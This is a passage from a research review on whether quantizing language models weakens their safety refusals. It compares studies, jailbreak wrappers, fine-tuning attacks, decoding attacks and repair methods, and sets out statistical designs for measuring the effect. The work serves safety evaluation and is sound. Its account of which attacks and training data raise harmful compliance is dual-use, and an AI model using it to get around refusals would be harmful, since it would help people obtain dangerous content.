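Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Q-resafe* that every quantization method they tested reduced safety, and that 4-bit builds were less safe than 8-bit ones. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct with direct AdvBench requests. Three of their four methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, train the model on examples. They gave these methods ten examples at a time, either ordinary conversations, harmful requests with harmful answers, or harmless-looking instructions with answers designed to make the model more compliant.

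The table shows harmful compliance rates with the ordinary and the openly harmful examples. Before quantization, the rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

| Method | Examples | Llama, 8 bits | Llama, 4 bits | Gemma, 8 bits | Gemma, 4 bits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQLM | Ordinary | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | Ordinary | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | Ordinary | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
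| AQLM | Harmful | 75.3% | 77.4% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| LLM-QAT | Harmful | 65.4% | 71.2% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| QLoRA | Harmful | 83.2% | 85.3% | 58.9% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives different figures for some of these cells, such as 83.7% instead of 71.2% for LLM-QAT on Llama.)

Compliance was higher at 4 bits than at 8 in every row for both models, and also with the third kind of example. The difference averaged 3.4 points over all 18 comparisons, which supports a small rise in compliance as precision falls. With ordinary examples, Llama's compliance had already risen by 15 to 41 points at 8 bits, and going down to 4 bits added less than 2 points.

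Rounding to 8 bits rarely has such an effect, so most of the rise probably came from the training. Training a 16-bit copy on the same ten examples would separate the two causes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a similar control, in which models went through the whole fine-tuning process, including quantization, but were trained on answers they had written themselves. Safety fell only slightly, and far less than with new material, so the paper attributes most of the damage to the content of the training data.

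Chen and colleagues also find that the disguised examples, many of which involve roleplay, can do more damage than openly harmful ones. This held for Gemma under all three methods but for Llama only under LLM-QAT. The roleplay was in the training data and the test requests were direct, so the result does not show that roleplay prompts become more effective after quantization.

AWQ does not train the model. Chen and colleagues tested it with a decoding attack, which changes the sampling settings to make replies more random. Under this attack, Llama's compliance was 29.8% at full precision and 42.4% with 4-bit AWQ, while Gemma's was 9.4% and 17.9%. AWQ therefore raised compliance by about 13 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. Measuring from Llama's 0.3% under ordinary sampling would make the effect look like 42 points. The paper also compares AWQ's 42.4% with AQLM's 18.5% and credits AQLM's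 fine-tuning for the lower rate, but the two rates come from different tests.

### Repairing a quantized model

Chen and colleagues propose a repair, also called Q-resafe. It uses the full-precision model to help build a set of preferred and rejected replies, then trains the quantized model on them with direct preference optimization. It updates only the weights it identifies as critical to safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues report that repaired models were about as safe as before quantization. For the Llama builds made with ordinary examples, a full return to the original level would mean a fall of 15 to 42 points.

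If a 4-bit model can learn to refuse about as often as its original, 4 bits are enough to represent refusal. The loss of refusals would come from the particular low-bit values that the quantizer or the fine-tuning selected.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety* describes a repair without retraining, which leaves the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4. The score for choosing those weights is

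SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β × I_gen(θ).

Here I_safe is the average squared gradient of a loss on AdvBench, which measures how sensitive that loss is to the weight θ. I_gen is the same quantity for ordinary conversation, and β sets the balance between them. The full method adds a similar score for fairness. Protecting weights takes extra storage. Keeping 5% of them at 16 bits would raise the average from 4 bits per weight to 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.6, not counting the quantization scales. Comparisons should therefore use an ordinary build of the same total size as the protected one.

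### Quantization combined with random sampling

The Banterhearts and Kaya experiments ran models at temperature 0. Many applications use a higher temperature, which gives less likely words a greater chance of being chosen. The model can then refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Six judge models scored about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 from each of the 161 configurations. The paper's summary results do not separate direct requests from those in jailbreak wrappers.

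Four-bit quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest rise, from 18.5% to 36.0%, was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization. These results are good evidence against a general collapse in safety at 4 bits, but weak evidence that quantization makes models safer. If rises and falls were equally likely, the rate would fall in at least seven of nine models about one time in eleven. The quantizer also changed along with the precision, so the results cannot isolate the effect of bit-width.

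Temperature affected the consistency of models' decisions more than their average attack success. Prasad and Pal found that the rate at which vulnerable models changed their decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where average attack success changed only modestly. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased harmfulness in its Llama-based models but had no discernible effect in its Mistral-based ones.

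An average rate can understate the risk from a user who tries again. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A request that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If quantization raised the single-attempt rate to 8%, the chance over ten attempts would be about 57%, so a 3-point difference would grow to 17 points.

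Prasad and Pal also calculated an index of whether quantization and temperature do more damage together than separately. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and they interpret the combined effect as mostly less than additive. This question cannot be answered for Llama 2 from Chen and colleagues' AWQ results, because they do not include an AWQ build under ordinary sampling.

### Steady refusal and stereotyped answers in larger models

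In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested much larger models. The main one, Qwen3.6-27B, refused 98% of direct harmful requests at every quantized precision. It also kept answering about 97% of multiple-choice questions about social bias correctly, and did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Ferrara also tested jailbreak-wrapped versions of the harmful requests, but the main results include a rate only for the direct ones.

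The series runs down to 1.13 bits per weight, but the builds near 2 bits and 1 bit come from a separate low-bit model that keeps nearly all its layers at the same precision. The lowest build made by rounding the original weights has 2.79 bits per weight. A 27-billion-weight model therefore still refused at slightly fewer bits per weight than the Q2_K build of Llama 3.1 8B uses. Model size is one possible reason, though training and the quantizer also differ.

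(The name of that build suggests 2 bits. Ferrara measured the actual files and found that such labels overstate the degree of quantization by 11 to 40%. Ferrara's essay for Tech Policy Press, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), instead states that labels understate compression "by a factor of three to 14". That range matches the reduction from 16 bits to the actual sizes, so the essay appears to have confused the two.)

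In *QuantiBias*, an independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of the model's replies to open-ended questions at the 4-bit step, 26.7% at the 2-bit step and 26.6% at 1 bit. This series has no 16-bit rate, so it cannot show how much of the stereotyping was there before quantization. The results support a more cautious claim than the abstract, which describes increased bias as the principal side effect of quantization.

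A smaller judge, from the same family as the tested model, gave rates of 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8%. Ferrara describes this series as rising and the independent one as roughly flat, and treats any trend as provisional. However, the increases are similar, at 3.6 percentage points for the smaller judge and 2.8 for the independent one. The smaller judge's series looks steeper because it starts much lower, so comparing precisions by ratio would exaggerate the disagreement between the judges.

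A second test, in which the model continues a given text, provides better evidence of a rise. The independent judge rated 13.5% of continuations as biased for the 4-bit build of the same Qwen model and 23.0% for the 2-bit build. With about 960 replies from each build, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. A model can therefore keep refusing direct requests while quantization changes what it writes in longer answers.

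Smaller models may not keep even their multiple-choice performance. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, at five precisions. At 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. Rath and Maliakkal found a clear dose-response trend for this measure. But it counts changes in only one direction, so some of those changes could be churn that cancels out in an overall score.

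### Why direct requests and jailbreaks may change at different precisions

Ferrara attributes the contrast to differences in the margin behind each decision. Safety training directly rewards refusing a plainly harmful request, so that decision should have a wide margin. It never directly targeted avoiding stereotypes in open-ended text, so the margin there should be narrower. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) address a related problem in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, which Kaya cites.

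Ferrara's formula for how often a model gives the undesired reply is the flip formula from *The Vulnerability Window* averaged over prompts:

R(b) = ∫ ρ(m) Φ(−m / σ(b)) dm,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, ρ(m) is the distribution of margins across prompts, and σ(b) is the standard deviation of the rounding noise at b bits. Under simple rounding, σ(b) doubles with each bit removed.

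The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks if wrapping a request in a jailbreak prompt narrows the margin for refusal, although Ferrara did not test this. In the example below, the margin is 8 for every direct request and 2 for every wrapped request, in units of the noise at 5 bits.

| Bits | Noise | Direct requests answered | Wrapped requests answered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
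| 4 | 2 | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 8 | 15.9% | 40.1% |

Lowering precision from 5 bits to 4 raises compliance by 14 points for wrapped requests and hardly at all for direct ones. Lowering it from 3 bits to 2 raises compliance by 14 points for direct requests and 9 for wrapped ones. Which type of request shows the larger increase therefore depends on the range of precisions tested, even though the noise affects every request equally.

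Under this formula, noise alone cannot raise compliance above 50% in a model that would otherwise refuse every request. Noise alone therefore cannot explain the disputed 77% compliance rate that the keyword rule gave Llama 1B for direct requests at Q2_K.

The assumption of unbiased noise is also doubtful for individual builds. Kaya found that two models shifted in opposite directions at 4 bits. The undesired reply became less common in one of them, but Ferrara's formula predicts that this never happens as precision falls. The formula may describe an average over many quantized builds better than the one file someone downloads.

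### The claim that quantized models are especially vulnerable

*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a filter for models on small devices, makes the stronger claim that quantization leaves models "highly vulnerable to jailbreak attacks". Some of the earlier papers it cites do not support this claim well. It cites Hong and colleagues for the greater susceptibility of quantized models, although other summaries describe that work as finding 4-bit quantization fairly benign. It also cites a 2024 paper by Egashira and colleagues, which concerns deliberately sabotaged models.

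Their own evidence is a comparison of two Llama 2 models before and after quantization to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations:

| Model | Test set | 16 bits | Quantized | Change, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 28.1% | 32.5% | +4.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Malicious Instruct | 25.0% | 28.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | AdvBench | 9.0% | 8.3% | −0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Malicious Instruct | 21.0% | 19.0% | −2.0 |

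Attack success rose slightly in the smaller model, from 28.1% to 32.5%, and fell slightly in the larger one. Even if Li and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests, the rise would give p = 0.12, treating the two sets of replies as independent. They interpret the contrast as showing that smaller models are more fragile. This is plausible given the 2-bit results elsewhere, but one model of each size is too little to establish it. They also report attack success of about 68% for a quantized Mistral 7B, but give no 16-bit rate for comparison.

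The test setup matters more than quantization here. Chen and colleagues measured 0.3% for Llama 2 7B on AdvBench at full precision, compared with 28.1% in *MOMAT*. That difference is more than six times the largest change Li and colleagues attribute to quantization. In their text, Li and colleagues give 28.1% and 25.0% as the undefended rates of the quantized model, but their table lists those figures for the 16-bit model.

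The filter lowered attack success to zero on both quantized 7B models without increasing refusals of harmless requests. It works outside the models and can block a request before it reaches them, so this result does not show that quantization caused the vulnerability. Kumar and colleagues' filters also lowered attack success to zero on every model they tested, quantized or not.

Both test sets consist of plain harmful instructions, so the comparison cannot support the paper's further claim that quantization weakens resistance to roleplay and multi-turn attacks.

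## How to measure and report a dose-response trend

The experiments covered so far used different requests, judges and bit counts, and few had enough prompts to compare jailbreak families. In a better test, researchers would send one large set of harmful requests, plain and in each jailbreak wrapper, to the original model and every quantized build, then check a sample of the labels by hand. They should write down their main comparisons before collecting any replies.

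### Amplification as a difference of differences

The quantity to estimate is amplification. For family f and a build with b bits per weight, it is

A = [p(f, b) − p(f, 16)] − [p(direct, b) − p(direct, 16)],

where p is the harmful compliance rate and 16 stands for the 16-bit original. If prefix injection rose from 20% to 35% while direct requests rose from 5% to 12%, amplification would be 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points. A wrapper that beats the direct request by the same margin at every precision has no amplification, however well it works.

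All four rates must come from the same underlying requests. The testers can then calculate a score for each request, counting a harmful answer as 1 and any other reply as 0:

score = (wrapped at b bits − wrapped at 16) − (direct at b bits − direct at 16).

The score runs from −2 to +2, and A is its average over all requests. A request that succeeds at every precision level or fails at every precision level scores zero, so differences in difficulty between requests cancel out.

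Every model needs a reference build at the same precision. In the four-family experiment, two models had no 16-bit build, which distorted the published slopes. If the largest model does not fit in memory at 16 bits, testers can use an 8-bit reference for all the models. The reference must run in the same software as the quantized builds. When the reference is the 16-bit original, testers should also run an 8-bit build of each model to measure background churn, as Kaya did.

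### Percentage points and log-odds

If the rate for direct requests rose from 5% to 20% and the rate for roleplay prompts rose from 60% to 75%, both would rise by 15 points. The log-odds of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale direct requests would rise by 1.56 and roleplay by 0.69. Roleplay's amplification, which is its rise minus the rise for direct requests, would therefore be zero in points and −0.87 in log-odds.

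The change in percentage points measures how many more harmful answers a build gives, which matters to someone deciding whether to release it. Log-odds are better for testing whether quantization had the same underlying effect on two model families. Testers should report both, and should not rank two families if one had the larger increase in percentage points and the other had the larger increase in log-odds.

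The disagreement disappears if both families start at the same rate, because the family that ends higher has then gained more on either scale. Testers can bring the starting rates closer by trying several wordings of each wrapper on a separate set of requests and keeping the wordings with similar rates at 16 bits. Choosing wordings on the main set would favour some that had done well there by luck, and their rates would tend to fall at other precisions. Direct requests usually start near zero, so the set also needs milder requests that the original model sometimes answers.

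Neither percentage points nor log-odds work well near 0% and 100%. A wrapper that already succeeds 97% of the time can gain at most 3 points, and the log-odds are undefined at 0%. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each count, but the result then depends on the number of prompts. With this correction, a rise from 0% to 33% is 3.4 log-odds units with 30 prompts and 5.7 with 300. For such cells, the raw counts are more informative than any log-odds figure.

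Ordinary confidence intervals can also extend below 0% or above 100%. For 3 successes in 30, the simplest formula gives −1% to 21%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calculates intervals on the log-odds scale and converts them back, which makes them more accurate near 0% and 100%. For 3 successes in 30, this method gives 3% to 27%.

### Measured bits, and one curve for each quantizer

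The horizontal axis of a dose-response curve should show measured bits per weight. File sizes are enough to calculate them:

bits per weight = 16 × size of quantized file / size of 16-bit file.

For the Q2_K build of Llama 3.1 8B, the sizes in llama.cpp's documentation give 16 × 2.95 / 14.96 = 3.16 bits per weight, well above the nominal 2.5. The calculation is necessary for every model because the same format can average a different number of bits per weight in each.

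A report should give the quantization recipe as well as the measured bits per weight, because the measured figure is only an average. The mixed build in Kaya's study averages 4.77 bits per weight and keeps certain matrices at 6 bits in the first and last eighth of the layers and in every third layer between them. Another build could reach the same average by keeping different layers at higher precision.

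Each quantizer needs its own curve. In Kaya's prefill test, four builds of Qwen2.5-3B with between 4.25 and 5.00 bits per weight differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.000048 after correction). Kadadekar warns about Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data weakens or reverses within each group. A single line drawn through k-quants, AWQ and GPTQ could make that error. K-quants built with an importance matrix also belong on a separate curve from those built without one. An AWQ build at a single bit-width can be plotted as a point beside the curves.

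Testers would need several builds, such as ones made with different calibration text, to describe Q3_K_S or 4-bit GPTQ in general rather than one file.

### How many requests to use

Two builds answer the same prompts, so the precision of the comparison depends on churn, the share of labels that change. If churn is ψ and the smallest shift worth detecting is δ, the approximate number of prompts is

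n = [1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size δ (80% power) at a two-sided 5% significance threshold. At 4 bits, about 18% of labels changed in two of Kaya's three models. With ψ = 0.18 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 560 prompts for one comparison between two builds.

| Labels that change | Prompts to detect a 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
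|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 696 | 249 | – |
| 18% | 1,568 | 563 | 139 |
| 30% | 2,614 | 940 | 234 |

(The shift in the overall rate can't be larger than the share of labels that changed, so one cell is empty.)

With 30 prompts and 18% churn, about five labels would change. Even if all five changed towards compliance, the exact p-value would be 0.06.

Measuring amplification takes more requests than measuring a single shift, because it combines the noise of two shifts. If churn is 18% for both the wrapped and the direct version, and the two sets of changes are unrelated, detecting 5 points of amplification takes about 1,130 requests. Labels for direct requests may change less often. In Kaya's test without prefill, only 3.4% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels changed at 4 bits. Using that figure for the direct version reduces the number of requests to about 670.

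JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful behaviours, so such a study would have to combine several benchmarks. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, combined AdvBench and HarmBench and removed near-duplicates, which left 876 requests. That would be enough for the second case above but not the first.

More main comparisons also require a larger sample. Three wrappers, six quantized steps and four models make 72 comparisons. If each had to pass the strictest threshold for 72 tests, detecting a 5-point shift at 18% churn would take about 1,290 prompts instead of 560. It would take about 750 with three planned comparisons, such as each wrapper at one chosen step on one model, and the rest of the curve treated as exploratory.

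*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for this kind of planning, which can use simulation when the same items are hard for both models. Simulation is the better choice for a complicated design. A formula for two independent groups would call for about 1,090 prompts per build to tell 20% from 25%, far more than this design needs.

### Several wordings of each wrapper

A result for one template applies to that template. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends testing many variants of an attack and proposes two summary measures. The first is

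variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

If five wordings succeeded on 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 50% of requests, the mean would be 24% and the sensitivity 0.52, so a paper that reported only the best wording would give a success rate about twice the mean. The second measure, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one wording succeeds.

The mean over wordings is a safer main outcome for a dose-response curve than the best rate or union coverage, which both rise when labels become less stable, even if the average stays the same. Testers should use identical wordings at every precision and show the curve for each one, because wordings in the same family can have different trends. If the curves rise for three prefix-injection wordings and fall for two, the family has no single trend.

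The evaluation procedure alone can change how attacks rank. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a change in procedure moved one attack family from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks. Every attack family therefore needs the same number of attempts.

### Repeated samples

Larsen measured how much labels vary under random sampling by generating replies to the 876 requests from four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had replies with more than one label.

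For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often the majority label from one or three samples matched the majority from all five:

| Temperature | One sample | Three samples |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures are somewhat flattering because the one or three samples are among the five. They also concern the label of each request. A dose-response study needs the average shift over many requests, whose variance is

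(τ² + (w₁₆ + w_b) / k) / n

for n requests and k samples per request from each build. Here w₁₆ and w_b measure how much labels vary between samples of the same request at 16 bits and b bits, and τ² measures how much the true shift varies between requests. More samples reduce only the second term, while more requests reduce both.

How much of the difference between builds is sampling noise depends on the model. When Kaya sampled replies in the prefill test, the labels from two runs of the same 16-bit Llama 3.2 3B differed on 18.9% of prompts, and those from a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4%. Nearly all the changes were therefore sampling noise, and for that comparison four replies to each of 140 requests would be about as precise as one reply to each of 560. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%, and the labels of its 4-bit build also varied more from sample to sample.

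Replies to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. They were identical in Kaya's setup, but Larsen's setup processed prompts in batches on a graphics card, and there Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text across all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts and Llama 3.1 8B for 73.4%. Larsen suspects small differences in floating-point arithmetic. Running the unquantized model twice would reveal this variation, so that researchers don't mistake it for an effect of quantization.

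The judge also adds noise. Qwen's five replies were identical for 154 prompts, but Larsen's judge gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, had a judge label each reply ten times and counted an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict, but the drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0. Running the judge at temperature 0 is the simplest remedy, whereas requiring unanimity changes what is measured, because a reply that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would count as a success only 35% of the time. The ten-verdict test also used only ten prompts, so a different result on one prompt moved the success rate by 10 points.

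### Separate labels, and harmless requests in the same wrappers

A judge should record separately whether a reply gives usable harmful help and whether it is coherent, because a single compliance label mixes the two. A reply that answers the request and then repeats itself would count as both harmful and incoherent. With separate labels, testers don't have to estimate the overlap between harmful and incoherent replies from totals, as was necessary for the INT4 build of Qwen3-1.7B. They can then report how many replies were refusals, harmful help, incoherent text or something else, such as a harmless general answer.

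Scoring by refusal phrases alone is inadequate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports one repeated-sampling test in which unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when scored this way. The rate was 50% when scored by a judge model and 42% in an informal manual review.

Researchers should also decide in advance how to score partial answers. Across Larsen's four models, 24.9% of requests changed label when partial answers had their own category. That fell to 17.8% when they were counted as compliance and 11.4% when they were counted as refusals.

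Badly quantized models sometimes write chat template markers into a reply, and a judge might then read part of the reply as a new turn. Kaya neutralised these markers before judging.

Harmless requests in the same wrappers, run at every precision, help to explain a change in harmful compliance.

| Harmful help at low precision | Harmless requests in the same wrapper | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
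| Rises | Still answered sensibly | Weaker refusal |
| Falls | Refused more often | Stronger reaction to the wrapper |
| Falls | More incoherent or off-topic replies | General damage |
| Falls | Answered sensibly, but out of character | Lost persona |

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's rate is usually biased even with a very large number of replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction from medical testing. It needs two figures from a sample of replies with human labels. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge labels harmful. Specificity, q₀, is the share of other replies that it labels not harmful. If the judge's overall rate is p, the corrected rate is

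θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge labels 20% of replies harmful at 16 bits and 30% at 3 bits. Compared with human labels at 16 bits, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 20%. Applying the same error rates to the 3-bit build gives (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 33%, an apparent rise of 13 points.

But the 3-bit build may produce vague or garbled replies that the judge often misclassifies as harmful help. If its specificity on those replies is only 0.80, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 17%. Harmful compliance would then have fallen by 3 percentage points, even though the uncorrected rate rose by 10. Wrappers also change how a model phrases a refusal, so testers have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each build and prompt family.

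*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of such a reversal. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −49.3 to −19.4, which made the wrong ranking look certain.

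The warning sign was a low value of the formula's denominator, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, so a small J makes the corrected rate unreliable. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, with intervals. Estimating separate error rates removed the false certainty in the biology case, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful.

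Human labelling can be the largest source of uncertainty. In the 3-bit example, suppose the judge scored 562 replies and humans labelled 100 truly harmful and 100 other replies. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-harmful and harmful replies with human labels. The 95% interval is then about ±13 points, and nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and then dividing the remaining labels to shorten the interval. Here the best split is about five non-harmful replies for each harmful one, which narrows the interval to ±11 points.

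Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor. If humans rated 15% of replies harmful in a random sample of the 3-bit build's output, the judge rated 28% harmful in that sample and 30% overall, and λ were 0.4, the estimate would be 15 + 0.4 × (30 − 28) = 15.8%. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, at +14.9 points.

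The two papers recommend different methods. Lee and colleagues show that alternatives such as PPI can be biased when the labelled replies come from a different mix than the test replies, while Fiedler shows that the older formula fails when error rates are shared between models. Drawing the labelled replies at random from the same build and prompt family as the scored replies reduces both problems.

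Labeling the full four-family experiment by hand would take 20,800 labels, at 200 for each combination of its 26 builds and 4 families. The main comparison needs only 800 labels per model, 200 for each of four cells (direct and wrapped, original and low-bit). For the rest of the curve, testers can use a quicker check from Kadadekar, who flags any build whose judged refusal and keyword refusal rates differ by 20 points or more.

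### Paired tests, equivalence and clustered intervals

The exact McNemar test, used in Kaya's study, is suitable for testing a shift in one family between two builds. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why comparing two models on the same questions has more power than comparing their averages. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect lost accuracy after changes such as quantization. The two-sided version is needed for refusal, because quantization can make a model comply more or less.

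Testers can use a bootstrap to calculate an interval for amplification, A. McNemar's test does not apply because A combines four replies per request. The testers draw requests at random with replacement, keep every reply to each request drawn, recalculate A, and repeat perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kaya used this approach for the linguistic rewrites in SORRY-Bench, resampling the 120 underlying questions and keeping all the rewrites of each one drawn.

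Treating those replies as independent would make the intervals too narrow. If each request has m wordings and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 500 replies give about as much information as 167 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error that is 50% too small makes the interval half as wide as it should be.

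Results are also clustered by model. Suppose prefix injection's amplification were +8, +3, −2 and +5 points in four models. The average is 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of −3.2 to +10.2 based on the spread between models. Thousands of requests could make the average for those four models very precise while leaving the result for a fifth almost unknown. Testers should say whether an interval describes the models tested or a new one.

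Running several tests together requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. If three wrappers gave p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20, the first would pass (0.012 is below 0.0167) and the second would fail (0.030 is above 0.025). The Benjamini–Hochberg method would count both as significant. It limits only the expected share of false findings among the significant results, so it suits an exploratory scan of many builds better than a main claim. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison, including any that a researcher might have left out of the report.

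Dunnett's test is another option when every quantized build in a series is compared with the same original model. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it to compare several language models with one baseline.

To claim that quantization had no effect, testers need an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is 5 percentage points and quantization changes the outcome on 18% of prompts without shifting the true jailbreak rate, about 620 prompts give an 80% chance that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With 30 prompts, the interval would be about ±13 points, so testers would have to report the result as undecided.

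### A logistic model with an interaction

A regression can combine all the families and precisions. For the reply to request i in family f from model m at precision b, a suitable starting point is

log-odds of harmful help = α + F_f + P_b + I_fb + u_i + v_m.

F is the effect of the family at 16 bits, P is the effect of precision on direct requests, and I is the interaction between family and precision. F and I are zero for direct requests, and P and I are zero at 16 bits. The interaction is therefore amplification on the log-odds scale. u lets some requests be harder than others, and v does the same for models.

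Suppose the original complies with 5% of direct requests and 20% of prefix injections, and a low-bit build has P = 0.69.

| | Original | Low-bit, I = 0 | Low-bit, I = 0.40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct request | 5.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Prefix injection | 20.0% | 33.3% | 42.6% |

Even without an interaction, prefix injection gains 8.8 percentage points more than the direct request, only because it starts higher. With an interaction of 0.40, the difference is 18.1 points. To get percentage-point differences from a fitted model, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) converts the log-odds to probabilities before and after adding a coefficient, then takes the difference.

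Those percentages describe a typical request and can differ from the average over all requests. If u has a standard deviation of 2 and a typical request has a 5% chance of success, the average success rate is about 13%. To get a figure that matches the observed rates, the testers should predict a probability for every request and average the predictions.

The simple model also assumes that precision affects every language model equally, which earlier results contradict. Letting P and I differ between models solves this, and with only a few models the easiest way is to fit each one separately. In the R package glmmTMB, which *Beyond State-of-the-Art* also used, the formula for one language model is

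harmful ~ family * level + (1 | request).

*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested a similar interaction, between the language model and the type of task.

Such models can make a result look more certain than simpler methods do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one comparison had a p-value of 0.046 in a paired analysis and below 0.001 in the regression. The paper attributes this to the regression's greater power, but a result that depends so much on the method deserves caution. The average score per request, with its bootstrap interval, needs fewer assumptions and should be the main result.

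### Levels, a monotone curve or a breakpoint

The formula above treats each precision as its own level, so it assumes no shape for the curve. This is the best default because a straight line fit the DAN-style series for Llama 1B poorly. However, with seven levels and three wrappers, the model has 18 interaction terms, compared with 3 for straight lines, and the estimate of each is more uncertain.

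A monotone curve assumes only that compliance never falls as bits are removed. The usual method averages neighbouring steps that break this rule. In the DAN-style series, it would replace the successive counts of 1, 2 and 0 with 1 each. The curve is smoother than separate levels and needs no assumption about where the rise begins. But compliance may fall at some steps because quantization can strengthen refusal, as *Silent Alarm* notes. A monotone curve would hide a real dip, so testers should plot the separate levels behind it and abandon the curve if a reversal is too large to be due to chance.

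A breakpoint model suits a family that stays flat and then rises. Its precision effect is

β × max(0, c − b),

where c is the bits per weight at which the rise begins and β is the rise in log-odds for each bit below that. Families can then differ in where they begin to fail and in how fast they do so afterwards. The standard k-quant ladder has only two steps below Q4_K_M, though, and two parameters can fit two points exactly. Builds such as Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L would add points where the curve seems to bend. Because the software searches for the best c, an ordinary significance test would find breaks too easily. Simulating data from a model without a break gives a fairer threshold.

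Fitting a straight line is reasonable when the results at the separate quantization levels already lie close to a line, over a range that every model shares. A report of the slope should state that range, for example "from 8.5 to 3.6 measured bits".

### What to report

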